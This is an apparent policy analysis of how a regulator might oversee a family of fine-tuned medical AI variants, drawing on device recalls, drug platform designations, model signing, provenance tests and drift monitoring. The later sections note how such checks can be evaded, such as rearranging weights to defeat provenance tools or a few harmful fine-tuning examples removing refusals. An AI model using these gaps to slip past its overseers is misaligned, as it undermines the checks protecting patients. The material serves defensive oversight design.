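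*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link between recalls and a lack of reported clinical validation. Of 950 devices, 60 had been recalled, and the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. The analysis adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, but not for whether the device included hardware. Part of the effect could therefore come from large scanner makers that add AI features without a clinical study and later recall the machines for mechanical faults.

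### Recalls caused by a change

Most recorded recalls of AI devices were caused by something other than a change. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) counted the causes listed for 162 recalls of AI devices and 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices. In the table, "A change" combines every category that names a change or the maker's control of changes.

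| Recorded cause | AI devices | Other 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 (42%) | 3,103 (7%) |
| Still under investigation by the maker | 37 (23%) | 4,011 (9%) |
| Process design or control | 22 (14%) | 5,787 (13%) |
| Device design | 13 (8%) | 6,207 (14%) |
| A change | 11 (7%) | 2,122 (5%) |
| Anything else | 11 (7%) | 21,870 (51%) |

With only 11 cases, the difference between 7% and 5% could easily be chance. If changes caused all 37 recalls under investigation, the share for AI devices would rise to 30%. Updates may also have introduced some of the 68 software design faults, since a bad update counts as a design fault.

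Lee and colleagues sorted 182 recalls by the problem the maker reported, and their figures leave only two that could have been for changes made after clearance. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. These early recalls suggest that many faults were already present at clearance, so the full review of the reference version is at least as important as the rules for later changes.

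These numbers don't show that updates to AI products are safe. Few of the devices had a change-control plan, and many makers may hardly have changed their models. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so a firm that quietly fixed a bad update would not appear in their data. A firm that retrains a family of forty models several times a year would have far more chances to introduce a fault.

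### Rules that would close the loopholes

A sentence or two in the hospital firm's approval would close most of these loopholes. The rule on decisions made by the maker alone takes the most work, because the overseer has to check changes that the firm considers too small to matter.

| Loophole | Device example | Rule for a family of AI variants |
|---|---|---|
| Moving comparator | Surgical meshes with a median of 33 ancestors | Compare every variant with the frozen reference version as well as with the latest release |
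| Split changes | Heart devices with a median of 50 supplements per approval | Add up all changes since the reference version, and require a full review when the total reaches a set limit or after a fixed number of years |
| Broad intended use | A surgical robot described as "Endoscope and accessories" | List each permitted task, document type and user group, and treat anything not on the list as outside the envelope |
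| Decisions made only by the maker | Changes recorded only in the maker's own files | Log every change with the overseer before release, including trivial ones, and let the overseer retest a random sample |
| Reliance on a withdrawn predicate | The three discontinued hips behind the ASR XL | Bar any variant withdrawn for a safety problem from serving as a comparator or starting point, and review its descendants |
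| Features combined from several predicates | The ASR XL's three separately matched features | Test the exact combination of model, adapter, instructions and tools that the hospital will use |
| Old evidence for a new design | Sprint Fidelis, approved without clinical data from people | Require new test results for every function that a change could affect |

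## Platform approvals and shared files on a common component

A firm that has to retest everything a change could affect can still keep some of its old evidence. Drug regulators have to decide how much evidence a company can reuse when several medicines share a component, such as a virus that carries genes into a patient's cells. Under a platform approval, the regulator accepts evidence on the shared technology once and lets the company use it for several products, but still reviews each product. The forty hospital versions share a base model, so a similar arrangement could spare the firm much repeated work.

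### What a platform designation covers

Congress created the platform technology designation in December 2022, in the same spending law that allowed change-control plans for devices. Section 506K of the federal drug statute sets out the conditions, and the FDA's *Platform Technology Designation Program for Drug Development* (2024) explains how the agency expects to apply them. A platform technology must be well understood and reproducible. It must also be essential to a drug's structure or function, be usable in multiple drugs that share structural elements, and support a standard way of making or developing those drugs.

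The FDA grants a designation only if the technology also meets three further conditions:

1. The FDA has already approved a drug that uses it.
2. Preliminary evidence shows that more than one drug could use it without harm to quality, manufacturing or safety.
3. It is reasonably likely to make both the company's work and the FDA's review significantly more efficient.

The second condition takes the most work to meet. The company has to show, using completed tests, that the new drug differs only minimally from the approved one. For example, the two might contain genetic sequences of similar length and chemistry and be made by nearly identical processes at the same site. The company should also summarize the results for all its products that use the technology, including those that never reached the market, so it can't present only its successes.

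Suppose a company sells a drug that uses a fatty particle to carry RNA to the liver, and it develops a second drug with a different RNA sequence in the same particle. It could cite the first drug's stability data to support the second drug's shelf life, and it might be able to skip a particular animal safety test. The FDA could also consider its earlier inspections of the company's factory. The company would still have to list the ways the difference between the drugs could cause a failure, and show that the second drug is safe and works.

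A designation does not approve any drug or entitle a later drug to priority review. Other companies can't use the data unless the owner gives them full rights to it. When a company changes the shared technology, it must file a supplement for each approved product that the change affects, although it can group the filings for manufacturing changes. It can also agree on a protocol for future changes in advance, much like a change-control plan for a device. The FDA can revoke a designation at any time if the technology no longer meets the conditions, and must explain why in writing.

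A company with a conventional drug can refer the FDA to its earlier application, but a company with a biologic, such as a vaccine or gene therapy, should submit the full information again. The FDA generally expects the holder of a biologics licence to know and control how the product is made. RAPS reports that the engineering society ISPE wants the simpler route to cover biologics too.

The programme is still small. The FDA's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, and companies can often reuse their own data without a designation. Sarepta Therapeutics received the first designation in June 2025, and BioCentury's *As Sarepta loses platform designation, pathway's future is uncertain* (2025) describes it as the only one the FDA had granted by late July. Krystal Biotech announced another later that year, for the modified herpes virus it uses to deliver genes.

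### The Sarepta revocation

Sarepta's designation covered AAVrh74, a virus the company uses to deliver genes. Its approved product Elevidys uses the virus to treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle. Sarepta was also testing the virus with other genes against several forms of limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, and might be able to reuse evidence from one therapy in applications for the next. Global Genes quotes Sarepta's chief scientific officer describing the designation as recognition of the technology's "reproducibility and adaptability".

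According to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta LGMD trials all hit by FDA hold*, the FDA granted Sarepta's platform technology designation on June 2, 2025. It announced the revocation on July 18, 46 days later. Three patients had died of acute liver failure. AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) reports that two were young Duchenne patients who could no longer walk. According to CGTLive's *FDA Revokes Sarepta’s Platform Technology Designation for Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy Vector* (2025), the third was a 51-year-old in an early trial of SRP-9004, a different product that used the same virus.

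The FDA explained that, given the new safety information, the evidence no longer showed that more than one drug could use the virus without an adverse effect on safety, so the technology no longer met the second condition. Sarepta had disclosed the first death in March, before the FDA granted the designation.

Revoking the designation did not take Elevidys off the market. The FDA separately halted the limb-girdle trials and asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first but agreed within days. By July 30 it had resumed shipments for patients who could walk, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). In November the FDA limited the approved use to those patients and added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about liver failure.

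The FDA was right to count a death in one product against the others, because the products shared the component most likely to be responsible. But a shared component may not be equally dangerous in every product. Patients who can't walk are often older and heavier, and they receive more of the virus because the dose of Elevidys depends on weight. A fault in the hospital firm's base model might likewise harm patients through the paediatric version but cause no harm in radiology letters. An overseer that suspends the whole family should therefore be able to lift the suspension for versions that turn out to be safe. It should also write the power to suspend into the approval, so that it doesn't need the firm's consent.

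Sharing a component also has an advantage, because reports about all the products can reveal a rare fault sooner. If a fault harms one patient in 1,000, a product with 500 patients has about a 39% chance of showing at least one case. Ten such products, with 5,000 patients in total, have a 99% chance. But somebody has to collect the reports in one place and recognize that they concern the same component.

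### Flu vaccines and individual gene editing

Reuse is easier to defend when only a small part of the product varies and that part's function is well understood. For example, manufacturers change the strains in flu vaccines in most years without running new trials to test whether the vaccine prevents disease. The World Health Organization recommends strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere, and the FDA decides which ones US vaccines should contain. Each manufacturer then files a supplement to its existing licence. The production process and the dose stay the same, and the manufacturer measures the amount of the main surface protein from each new strain.

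These measurements show that the manufacturer has made the vaccine properly, but not how well it will protect people. US estimates of effectiveness ranged from 60% in the 2010–11 season to 19% in 2014–15, partly because circulating strains sometimes differ from those in the vaccine. The same manufacturing process can also work differently on a new strain. In 2010 Australia suspended the use of seasonal flu vaccine in children under five after an unusual number had fever convulsions following CSL's vaccine. The company's later research suggested that its method of breaking up the viruses had left more fever-causing material in that season's vaccine.

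Gene editing allows reuse on a smaller scale. In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a drug made for him alone. He had an inherited disorder that prevented his liver from clearing ammonia. The drug consisted of fatty particles carrying two kinds of RNA. One contained the instructions for an enzyme that changes a single letter of DNA, and the other, the guide RNA, led the enzyme to his mutation. For a child with a different mutation, the doctors can keep the particle and often the enzyme, and design a new guide.

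His doctors have since planned to treat children with several related disorders under one trial protocol. Each new guide needs its own tests, because it could lead the enzyme to the wrong place in the DNA. In November 2025, the FDA's commissioner at the time and its head of biologics described a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such treatments. A developer would target a known biological cause, confirm the edit, and compare the patient's progress with the usual course of the disease. After success in several consecutive patients, each with an individual therapy, the FDA could move towards marketing approval, and the developer could use the data to support further products. The agency followed this with draft guidance in February 2026.

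| Product | Stays fixed | Varies | New evidence each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu vaccine | Production process, dose and quality standards | Virus strains | Identity and amount of each strain |
| Individual gene editor | Fatty particle and often the enzyme | Guide RNA | The intended edit, a search for unintended edits, and the patient's response |

In both cases, scientists know what the varying part does and can test it directly. Safety data on the fatty particle remains useful when the guide changes, because the particle does not change.

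### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA began to consider how device makers might reuse evidence about a base model, which it calls a "foundation model". The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft guidance. In it, the agency asks the public 26 questions and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since the FDA's guidance on earlier AI devices came several years after its 2019 discussion paper.

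The FDA proposes to assess the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The scale for independence runs from giving general information, through directing someone to act, to acting under supervision or alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's detailed account, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Advising someone how to adjust their insulin is much riskier, even when presented as information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the advice less directive.

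The maker would then test the finished device as hospitals or patients will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". The hospital firm would therefore test the model together with its adapter, instructions, filters and tools.

The tests would resemble those for doctors, who can't be examined on every case they might meet. The maker would first run a large set of non-clinical tests, chosen from ten elements according to the device's purpose and risk.

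| Group | Element | What testers might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Escalation in time, but without sending everyone to hospital |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to gradual drift in long conversations, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
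| Clinical skill | Gathering and analysing information | Missing follow-up questions and premature conclusions |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clear language, empathy and signs that users trust the device too much |
| Generalizability | Reliability | Different answers when testers repeat or reword a question |
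| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
| Agents | Planning and using tools | Recognition of tool errors, and human approval before irreversible actions |

The maker would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance. The judges, whether experts or another language model, would be independent of both the maker and the base model's developer. Public test sets have known problems. For example, a model may have seen the questions in training.

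The list covers many faults that matter in the hospital family, such as wrong doses for children and errors in Spanish. It probably covers the side effects of fine-tuning less well. If fine-tuning left a cardiology version able to explain how to poison someone, that version might fail a test of whether it stays within scope, but only if the testers thought to ask about poisoning. Covington also notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much testing each level of risk requires.

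The maker would then check the device under more realistic conditions. It could run the device on past patients' data, or let it work alongside staff without showing them its answers. Other options are conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' reviews of real cases, and a prospective study, which not every device would need. When a question has no single correct answer, the standard could be a clinician panel's consensus or a median clinician's performance.

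### A confidential file on the base model

The paper's closest parallel to a drug platform is the Foundation Model Device Master File. A master file is a confidential file on a component. The regulator holds it, and other applicants may cite it with the file owner's permission. The FDA already has such a programme for devices and asks whether developers of base models should be able to use it voluntarily.

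Suppose the developer of the hospital firm's base model submits a file to the FDA and permits the firm to cite it in its own application. The FDA's reviewers would then consult the file. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on health tests and for subgroups of patients, and the developer's commitments about updates. If ten firms used the same model, the developer would submit the information once instead of ten times. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each firm would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective.

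This would save work, but the firm might never see the file. If the file recorded that the model tended to confuse two units of dosage, the FDA's reviewers would know and the firm might not, even though the firm designs the tests. The FDA's expectation for biologics would be a useful precedent. If a vaccine maker has to know and control how its product is made, a medical AI firm should at least know its base model's main failures. An overseer could require the developer to share the list of known failures with every firm that cites the file, while letting the developer keep the architecture secret.

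Developers may also see little reason to take part. The FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics suggests that openness could help developers compete for medical customers, which seems plausible for smaller developers, but the largest may not consider the medical market worth the effort.

### When the vendor changes the model

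The FDA asks how a device maker should detect and judge changes to a base model that runs on the model developer's servers. Innolitics recommends a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes. In 2024 it also proposed rerunning a performance test every night, which would catch an unannounced change sooner than weekly questions would. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines avoids most of this problem.

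After a change, the maker could repeat the original tests and compare the results with the pre-approval results, much as the hospital firm compares each variant with its frozen reference version. The FDA has not decided what should happen next. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect.

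A PCCP could cover some changes, such as a new template or a monthly update to the documents that the hospital firm's model retrieves. But Hall Render points out that it is hard to specify in advance how a generative model will change. The developer's next model would also still need a new review under the firm's boundary.

### Less evidence before approval, more afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which proposed this trade in 2024, argues that a pre-approval study tests one version in one group of patients, often months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The trade would also let companies postpone much of the cost until they had revenue. Innolitics sells its services to such companies, but its point about unpredicted failures is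 sound. A small trial of the Sprint Fidelis lead would probably have missed the fractures that later patients suffered.

Trading earlier tests for later monitoring also means that some patients encounter faults those tests would have caught. If a fault harms one patient in 500, the hospital firm's software handles 10,000 patients a month, and monitoring takes two months to find the fault, about 40 people will have been harmed by then. The trade therefore makes more sense for rare or unforeseeable faults than for those that a few thousand test cases would reveal.

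Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will go through with it. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed post-approval data to settle some remaining questions, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. The monitoring might also require new legal powers, because current quality rules require new checks when a design changes, and a generative device can get worse without any distinct change. Sarepta's initial refusal to stop shipments is another reason for caution, since post-approval evidence protects patients only if someone acts on it quickly.

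### Reactions to the paper

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because, they say, the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That is reasonable for faults in the model, but a hospital that changes the instructions or ignores warnings should bear some responsibility too.

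In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales of risk but wants objective criteria and worked examples. Without these, it argues, two makers could classify similar devices differently, and companies could design around sharp boundaries between categories. The Chamber also objects to the term "competency" because it might suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care.

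The Chamber's criticisms are largely fair, though its members include device makers and developers of base models. A narrow list of tasks would make the boundary of an approval easier to enforce, but the tests should go beyond those tasks because fine-tuning can damage a model's behavior on others. Lenz makes the related criticism that the FDA doesn't explain how makers should define the purpose of a device with such varied outputs, although the pass marks depend on that definition.

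### How far the comparison with drugs holds

For both drug platforms and base models, much of the evidence concerns the shared component and is the same for every product. For example, all forty hospital versions share the origin of the base model's training data. A serious fault in the base model can affect them all, so the overseer needs to know which products use it, as the FDA did with AAVrh74. Requiring one fully approved product first would also work well for AI, since it would give the overseer a reference version.

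The comparison is weakest for fine-tuning, because no part of the finished model corresponds to the fatty particle, which stays the same when the guide RNA changes. Full fine-tuning changes the base model's own weights. A LoRA adapter leaves the original file intact, but both sets of weights together produce every answer. The base model's refusal scores are therefore weak evidence of the variant's.

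The FDA's criteria for drug platforms would probably exclude fine-tuning. For RNA platforms, the draft guidance describes manufacturing steps that are not sensitive to their inputs, so changing the sequence doesn't affect product quality. It lists input-sensitive steps among the technologies that could be unsuitable. Fine-tuning is extremely sensitive to its input, since ten harmful examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5's refusals. A company also can't show that two models have "minimal differences" by measuring how far the weights moved.

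Agents and other products that don't change the weights are closer to drug platforms, because the base model is the same component in each. New instructions or tools can still change its behaviour. The table lists evidence the hospital firm might be able to keep, provided the base model's file hasn't changed.

| Evidence on the base model | New instructions or tools, same weights | New adapter |
|---|---|---|
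| Origin of the original training data | Keep | Keep, and add records for the new data |
| The developer's security and quality procedures | Keep | Keep |
| Known failures | Keep as a list of things to test | Keep as a list, and look for new failures |
| Scores for medical knowledge | Keep as a baseline, and retest a sample | Retest |
| Refusals and other safeguards | Retest | Retest |
| Performance with patients' records | Retest | Retest |

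For a new adapter, the firm can reuse mostly facts about how the developer made the base model and few about how the finished version behaves. This saves reviewers from reading the same documents forty times, but it doesn't reduce the number of safety tests. If another company's product reveals a fault in the base model, the firm should lose the right to reuse evidence until somebody has checked whether the hospital versions have the same fault.

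## Keeping variants inside the boundary after approval

Checking whether a base-model fault affects the hospital versions requires knowing which versions are in use and which files they run, so the overseer needs a register with one record per variant. The table shows what the record might contain for an invented variant, Cardiology 3.

| Stage | Entry in the register |
|---|---|
| Registration | Fingerprints of the base model, adapter and instructions, the training data, the seed, and any earlier version it started from |
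| Testing | Scores, pass marks, failed attempts, and the versions of the questions and scoring program |
| Release notice | Start date, hospitals, what has changed, and the version it replaces |
| Monitoring | Weekly results and every alarm |
| Incident report | What happened, the exact files involved, and recent changes |
| Withdrawal | Reason, the date each hospital stopped using it, and the descendants that need review |

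### Signed files

A file's hash is a short string calculated from its contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash. A digital signature on the hash shows who vouched for it. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a tool for signing models of any size in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. According to NVIDIA, which signs models in the same format, one signature covers the hashes of all the model's files, including its configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A firm therefore can't replace the tokenizer and keep the old signature.

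A LoRA adapter is a separate file from the base model, so the overseer can also confirm that a variant descends from the approved base by comparing the base file's hash with the approved hash. The overseer can read the adapter's rank from its dimensions.

A hash covers only the file that the firm signed, but the firm's server might run a cheaper quantized copy. That copy has a different hash and needs its own entry and tests. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, which is a proposal, not an adopted standard, would extend signing to quantized weights, running systems and individual answers, but it does not include any check of behaviour. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating it should expose.

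### Statistical tests of descent

Hashes don't help when full fine-tuning has changed every weight, or when the overseer can only query the product. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool for the first case. It samples weights from the same positions in two models and measures how similar those weights are. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100–300 MB of about 15 GB and takes two minutes. On one of its measures, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

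The tool found the right parent for all 13 derived models in its main test and made no false match in 107 comparisons. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 79% and the false-match rate as high as 2.8%, at 95% confidence. The tool can't detect distillation, because the student shares no weights with its teacher. It also found no match for a model whose makers had expanded it from 32 layers to 48. Deliberately rearranging the weights can defeat three of the tool's four measures.

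The tool can help enforce a ban on merging if the overseer can name the likely parents. For a merge with published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, although it labelled the overall result ambiguous.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a way to test whether one model is derived from another using only the suspect model's answers. The method picks 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong and on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. Derived models tend to inherit these mistakes. In one example, a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B matched its parent's answers on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched them on 10.

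Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Four older methods each detected at most 19.4%. One of them, from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), compares a suspect model's similarity to the source with that of unrelated control models. Much of the gap between Stemma and the older methods came from differences in prompt format. When every model received plain prompts, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma detected 89.8%. A check takes 38 seconds, after a few minutes of preparation for each source model.

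Even a 1% false-positive rate is a problem when an overseer screens many products. If 50 of 1,000 medical products secretly used a suspended base model, Stemma would flag about 44 of them along with nine or ten innocent products, so almost one flag in five would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the score alone for enforcement, and they did not test it against companies that try to evade it. A base model's developer could look for further evidence with the method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which tests whether text from the suspect model correlates with the order of the base model's training examples.

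These tests rely on traits that survive fine-tuning, so a match reveals little about what fine-tuning has changed. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool classed one fine-tuned model as a quantized copy because its weights had barely changed, yet a very small change can remove a model's refusals. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by the internal directions that represent refusal. It identified the correct base family for all 76 derivatives it tested, but a match doesn't measure how often a variant refuses.

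### Proof of training and testing

The overseer may also want proof that the firm trained a variant as declared. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation followed stated steps, and it keeps the private data hidden. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs that a variant came from a public base model through an agreed training program and a fixed dataset.

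These certificates take a lot of computation to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of LoRA training takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would occupy a graphics processor for 34 to 69 hours, and the hospital firm's 70-billion-weight model would presumably take longer. *FlashProve-Next* reports that proving a model's answers takes 71–93 times the computation needed to read the prompt, and the proof covers an integer approximation of the model. The computation required may be falling fast, since Xia and colleagues list a vendor that reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight model.

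Spot checks require less computation. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers and steps. The company doing the training saves the values at the edges of each block and hands over their hashes. The customer later picks some blocks to be recomputed in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't tamper with and that signs a record of what it ran. On models with 8 and 14 billion weights, the method added 11–36% to training time and needed 131–304 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples.

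If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, checking ten at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only one block is false, the chance is 1%. Someone who cheats may not need many false blocks, because a few harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend guarding against poisoned data by checking, at every step, the block that receives the data.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses similar hardware for testing. The developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted questions, so neither sees what the other loaded. The hardware then signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. This would let the hospital overseer keep its test questions from the firm.

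Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on a graphics processor. If each of the 3,000 screening questions in the 400-variant plan took 300 tokens, screening one variant would cost about $52 and take nearly six days, instead of about $1 and 75 minutes. They expect suitable graphics processors to cut the cost difference to as little as five times. The prototype's signed score is valid only for the four-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B it ran, which scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, while the unquantized model scored 58.9% in the ordinary set-up.

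A flawless training certificate for the *SafeTune* model would confirm that its makers used ordinary medical consultations, but it wouldn't show that the model no longer refuses requests it once refused. A signed test score measures behaviour, but only on the questions in the test. For the hospital family, hashes and tests run on the overseer's own machines are probably enough. Trusted hardware is more useful when a developer won't let its weights leave its premises.

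### Monitoring for performance drift

Cardiology 3 can get worse without any change to its files, for example if the hospital adopts a new record template or starts admitting older patients. Clinicians have to review a sample of current summaries to detect this decline. Rerunning a fixed set of questions every week won't detect it, because an unchanged model gives nearly the same answers to the same questions. The fixed test is still worth running because it can expose a swapped model or a broken filter.

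Suppose 2% of Cardiology 3's summaries contain a serious error, and clinicians review 100 summaries a week. Over four weeks, the firm expects 8 errors in 400 summaries, and it sets the alarm at 15. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the alarm has a 64% chance of going off at the end of the first four weeks, and on average it takes just over six weeks to go off. If Cardiology 3 writes 2,000 summaries a week, it will have produced about 250 extra faulty ones in that average time.

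A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. Even with the threshold at 15, a version with no drift has a 1.6% chance of an alarm in any four weeks. Across forty versions, that is about eight false alarms a year.

Reviewing 100 summaries a week for each version would also mean 4,000 reviews a week. If the firm can do only 400, or ten per version, it can pool the results. A doubling of errors across the whole family would still have a 64% chance of triggering the alarm in the first week. But if only Cardiology 3 got worse, the firm would need forty weeks to collect 400 reviews of it. It makes sense to use most of the reviews on versions that have recently changed or whose errors could do the most harm.

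### AEGIS

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, turn monitoring and updating into explicit rules for medical AI. At each update, their software decides separately whether a new version may be released and whether the version already in use is still safe. For the new version, it takes the first of these decisions that applies:

1. Reject the version if any safety measure is below its floor.
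2. Send it to clinical review if performance is close to the floor, or has fallen too far below a fixed reference.
3. Approve it with closer monitoring if the incoming data has shifted moderately, or if a combined score for qualities such as fairness is too low.
4. Approve it if it passes every check.

The software raises an alarm if the version in use falls below its own performance floor on new data, does much worse on that data than on the fixed test set, or faces a drastic shift in the data. It measures the shift with a drift score, which is the share of input features, such as those based on heart rate, whose distribution has changed significantly. In the sepsis trial, a score from 0.30 to 0.70 counted as moderate and one above 0.90 as drastic.

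The team tried the rules on a simple model for predicting sepsis, with a reference sensitivity of 72.3%.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision on the new version | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 72.3–75.3% | 0 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Another hospital | 80.9% | 0.41 | Approve with closer monitoring | No |
| 7 | Clean data, but a contaminated training set | 70.2% | 0 | Clinical review | No |
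| 8 | 100 patients with extreme false values | 69.7% | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean data | 82.4% | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

The researchers designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the table shows that the software follows its rules, not how well it detects real faults. The table also reveals a flaw in those rules. The round 8 version was slightly worse than the round 7 version, and both had fallen by more than the permitted 1.5 points, but only the round 7 version went to clinical review, because the scheme defers the comparison with the reference when the alarm goes off. Afdideh and colleagues argue that danger from the old version strengthens the case for releasing the new one. They may be right, but someone should still review a replacement that has got worse. The team also left a gap between the drift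 scores that trigger closer monitoring and those that trigger an alarm, to stop decisions from switching back and forth, so a score of 0.80 would trigger neither.

A test on real differences between two hospitals is more informative. With batches of 100 patients from the second hospital, the drift score never reached 0.30. It reached 0.30 in 11% of batches of 200 and in every batch of 500, and none of the same-hospital batches caused a false alarm. An intensive-care unit that admits 50 patients a week would need ten weeks to collect 500. The score also measures drift only in the inputs. If doctors change which drug they give for a condition, patients' records on admission can look the same even though the correct advice has changed.

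In a second trial, on software that outlines brain tumours in scans, AEGIS approved an update only if it scored at least as high as the last approved version. Scores measured overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 1. Update 7 scored 0.742. AEGIS rejected the next five updates, which scored from 0.698 to 0.723, although all were above the safety floor of 0.676. If AEGIS had allowed a fall of slightly more than 0.019 at each update, it would have approved all five, because each approved version becomes the new standard. The total fall would have been 0.044, a small cumulative drift.

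### Incident reports and the division of duties

A gradual decline in a model's performance can go unreported even when someone notices it. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on AI devices in the FDA's adverse event database, which found that drift doesn't count as an adverse event. The hospital's overseer could fix this by making every monitoring alarm reportable. If a patient reacts to penicillin after Cardiology 3 omits the allergy, the report should also include the saved input, so the firm can test other versions on it.

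The firm may be unable to repair a fault in the base model, and the base model's developer may know nothing about hospital wards. Williams and colleagues compare three ways to assign responsibility for modified models.

| New duties fall on | Examples | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The modifier | Register, update documentation, test the modified model and report incidents | The regulator can act directly against a risky modification | There are many small firms to supervise, and some lack the information or access they need |
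| The original developer | Test likely modifications, vet customers, limit fine-tuning and revoke access | The rules cover fewer companies, which generally have more resources | The developer can't foresee every modification and may ban useful ones |
| Neither | Follow voluntary guidance, and face claims for damages after harm | Fewer companies have to comply with new rules | The regulator can't step in, and victims may struggle to prove fault |

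They recommend voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers, and requiring original developers to plan for likely modifications. They would wait for evidence of harm before regulating modifiers, then start with those who knowingly weaken safeguards or have other reasons to expect an unacceptable risk. Rules that covered only original developers would be easy to avoid, since a company could set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning.

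This caution is reasonable for a market with thousands of small developers. It suits the hospital firm less well, because a firm can weaken a model's refusals without knowing it. One example duty for original developers is to limit fine-tuning to 10% of the original compute, but this would not stop small harmful changes. An overseer who approves a family, however, already deals with the modifier and can set duties as terms of the approval, without waiting for a new law.

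For the hospital family, each duty could go to whoever is best placed to see the problem. The base model's developer would disclose known failures and planned changes. The firm would keep the register and test and monitor its versions. It would also answer for the finished product, even when the fault comes from the base model, because only the firm has tested the combination. By contract, it could recover some of its losses from the developer. The hospital would report incidents and warn the firm about new templates or patient groups.

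### Open weights

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many duties on original developers are impractical for open models. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers fine-tune it and cut off their access. Once a firm has downloaded open weights, the developer can publish a warning or a corrected model but can't recall the copy.

The hospital firm then has to do more of the work. It has to follow the developer's warnings and know which of its versions each warning affects. But it can inspect the weights, and nobody else can change its copy without its knowledge. The overseer can still order the firm to stop supplying hospitals.

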